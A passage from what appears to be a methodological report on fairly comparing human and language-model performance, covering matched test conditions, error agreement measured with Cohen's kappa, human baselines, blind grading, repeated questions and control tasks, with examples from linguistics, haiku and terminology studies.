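
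Andrew Lampinen (2023) put a few examples in the models' prompts to make up for the difference in preparation. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the ones people had seen. The original gap in performance came from the preparation, so it wasn't evidence that the models lacked the grammatical ability.

Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: limiting machines as people are limited, limiting people as machines are limited, and adapting the task to each. Zhou and Firestone took the second approach with image classifiers that had confidently labelled patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The classifiers had to choose from a fixed list of labels and had no way to indicate, as a person could, that the picture showed nothing in particular. When people also had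 to choose from a list, they agreed with the classifiers more often than chance would predict.

Differences between people and models can remain even when the comparison is fair. Firestone cites a study in which nine image-recognition networks had to decide whether two shapes were the same. People learned one such problem from six examples, while the best network was not significantly better than chance after a million. The test is unlikely to explain this gap, because the pictures were simple and both groups chose between the same two answers.

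When testing for the gaps in this report, people and models should work under comparable conditions. If the model has to answer at once, people should answer quickly and without notes. If people may count syllables on their fingers, the model should be allowed to write out its reasoning.

### Do the gaps differ in kind?

People's gaps may differ in kind from those of models. People often fail to notice that something they know is relevant, whereas GPT-4o failed to produce a rhyme when the task required one. But researchers have mostly given people and models different tasks, so the apparent difference could also come from the choice of tasks.

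In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), jurors from the International Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for school students, graded AI systems' solutions with the official grading schemes. The strongest systems reached medal level but tended to miss broad patterns that human contestants sometimes described correctly. They also sometimes gave contradictory analyses of the same phenomenon in different parts of a problem. The systems wrote a separate explanation for each part, which gave them more opportunities to contradict themselves than a contestant who explains the phenomenon once.

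*Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) found that models' generalisations differed from people's in both degree and kind. People who saw a new verb in active sentences extended it to passive ones almost without exception, even when they had no explicit evidence of what it meant. The paper acknowledges that people may have treated the task as a game about language, but argues that they could do so only because they already had a link between active and passive forms.

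Students and models can also be compared by how much a hint helps them. Most students who had memorised the fortress story could use it once they got a hint. Llama-3.1-8B recovered less fully. After Saxena and colleagues gave it a reminder and brief training, it predicted most characters' behaviour correctly but still got most of the judgment questions wrong. A hint can also supply missing knowledge rather than prompt the use of existing knowledge, so the most useful hints for this comparison give no part of the answer.

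It also matters whether errors follow a consistent wrong rule, such as that a haiku has a 5-8-5 syllable pattern. A pupil whose mistakes change from day to day may have several half-formed ideas, or may know the rule and apply it carelessly. Testers can repeat questions and check whether any rule predicts the errors.

They can also check whether people and models make mistakes on the same questions. Suppose a person and a model each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both should be right on about 64 questions and both wrong on about 4, so their results match on 68. If both are wrong on 16, they match on 92. Cohen's kappa corrects for the matches expected by chance:

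(0.92 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.75

A kappa near zero would mean that the model and the person make unrelated errors despite their equal scores. The person's error rate would then be a poor guide to what the model's errors mean.

An error that a human would be unlikely to make does not imply that the model lacks understanding. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how unlike human errors a model's errors must be before they count against an ability. A catastrophic pattern of errors would clearly count, but the disputed models make some strange mistakes while matching or beating people elsewhere. An unusual error is a reason not to apply the human rates to models, but it does not establish what the right rates are.

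### What a diagnostic test needs

A good test starts with a matched human baseline, in which each person defines the concept, then classifies, writes and edits examples under the same instructions and scoring as the model. If 10% of people's answers and 27.5% of the model's were wrong, 100 independent answers from each would be enough to tell the rates apart, because the difference would be more than three standard errors. Several answers about one concept are not independent, so a real study would need more. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes that people, unlike algorithms, get tired, so a long test also needs breaks.

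Testing people who understand a concept shows only how often they can explain it but fail to apply it. Researchers also need the rate among people who lack that understanding. To estimate it, they could invent a verse form and teach one group only the wording of its definition, while another group practises until it can use the form reliably. They could do the same with models, training some on the definition alone and others on varied uses. A gap that is common after rote learning and rare after practice would be good evidence of missing understanding. This assumes that the practised group understands the form, but the assumption would at least be explicit.

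Graders should not know whether an answer came from a person or a model. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) uses a case study to show how human bias can affect the interpretation of such comparisons.

Testers also need to repeat questions in identical form. Suppose a model rejects 12% of its own haiku, and two identical requests for a verdict on the same poem give different answers 10% of the time. If each verdict has the same chance *q* of being the less common one, then

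2*q*(1 − *q*) = 0.10

so *q* is about 5%. Nearly half of the rejections could then come from sampling. People should repeat some questions too, after long enough to forget their first answers.

The paired tasks should be equally difficult for someone who understands the concept. This is hard to arrange, because what is easy for people may be hard for models. In the linguistics contest, a problem about the language Komnzo seemed easier for the AI systems, and one about Iquito seemed easier for the contestants. Grzankowski and colleagues say models have trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens instead of separate letters. A control task can measure such obstacles. If a model can't write lines of five, seven and five syllables when the prompt never mentions haiku, its failed haiku are weak evidence about whether it has the concept.

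Tests that ask models to judge definitions also need a control, because a model may miss an error in the definition of a term it understands. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) gave models a set of definitions, some of them deliberately made false. Every model missed the same 69 false definitions, 62 of which had a structural change, such as a missing part. One definition of a conversational system stated that "the interaction resembles a human dialog" but left out that the interaction is between the user and the system. The paper concedes that people would also find this hard to spot. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted another incomplete definition even though its reasoning stated the missing part in its own words, so it had the information but did not detect the omission.

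Finally, the test should measure the same ability in several ways. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) tested grammar in many languages, both by comparing the probabilities of sentences and by prompting for a judgement. In the languages with the most resources, the smallest Gemma 3 model, before any training as an assistant, scored 47 percentage points higher when tested by probabilities than by prompting. For the largest, the difference was 7 points. Someone who only prompted the small model would have greatly underestimated its sensitivity to grammar.

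If a model fails every reasonable test of the same knowledge, the failure is much harder to blame on the design of the tests. But the more tests a model takes, the more likely it is to pass one by luck. Testers should therefore choose the tests in advance, check any success on new questions, and give people the same number of chances when comparing them with the model.
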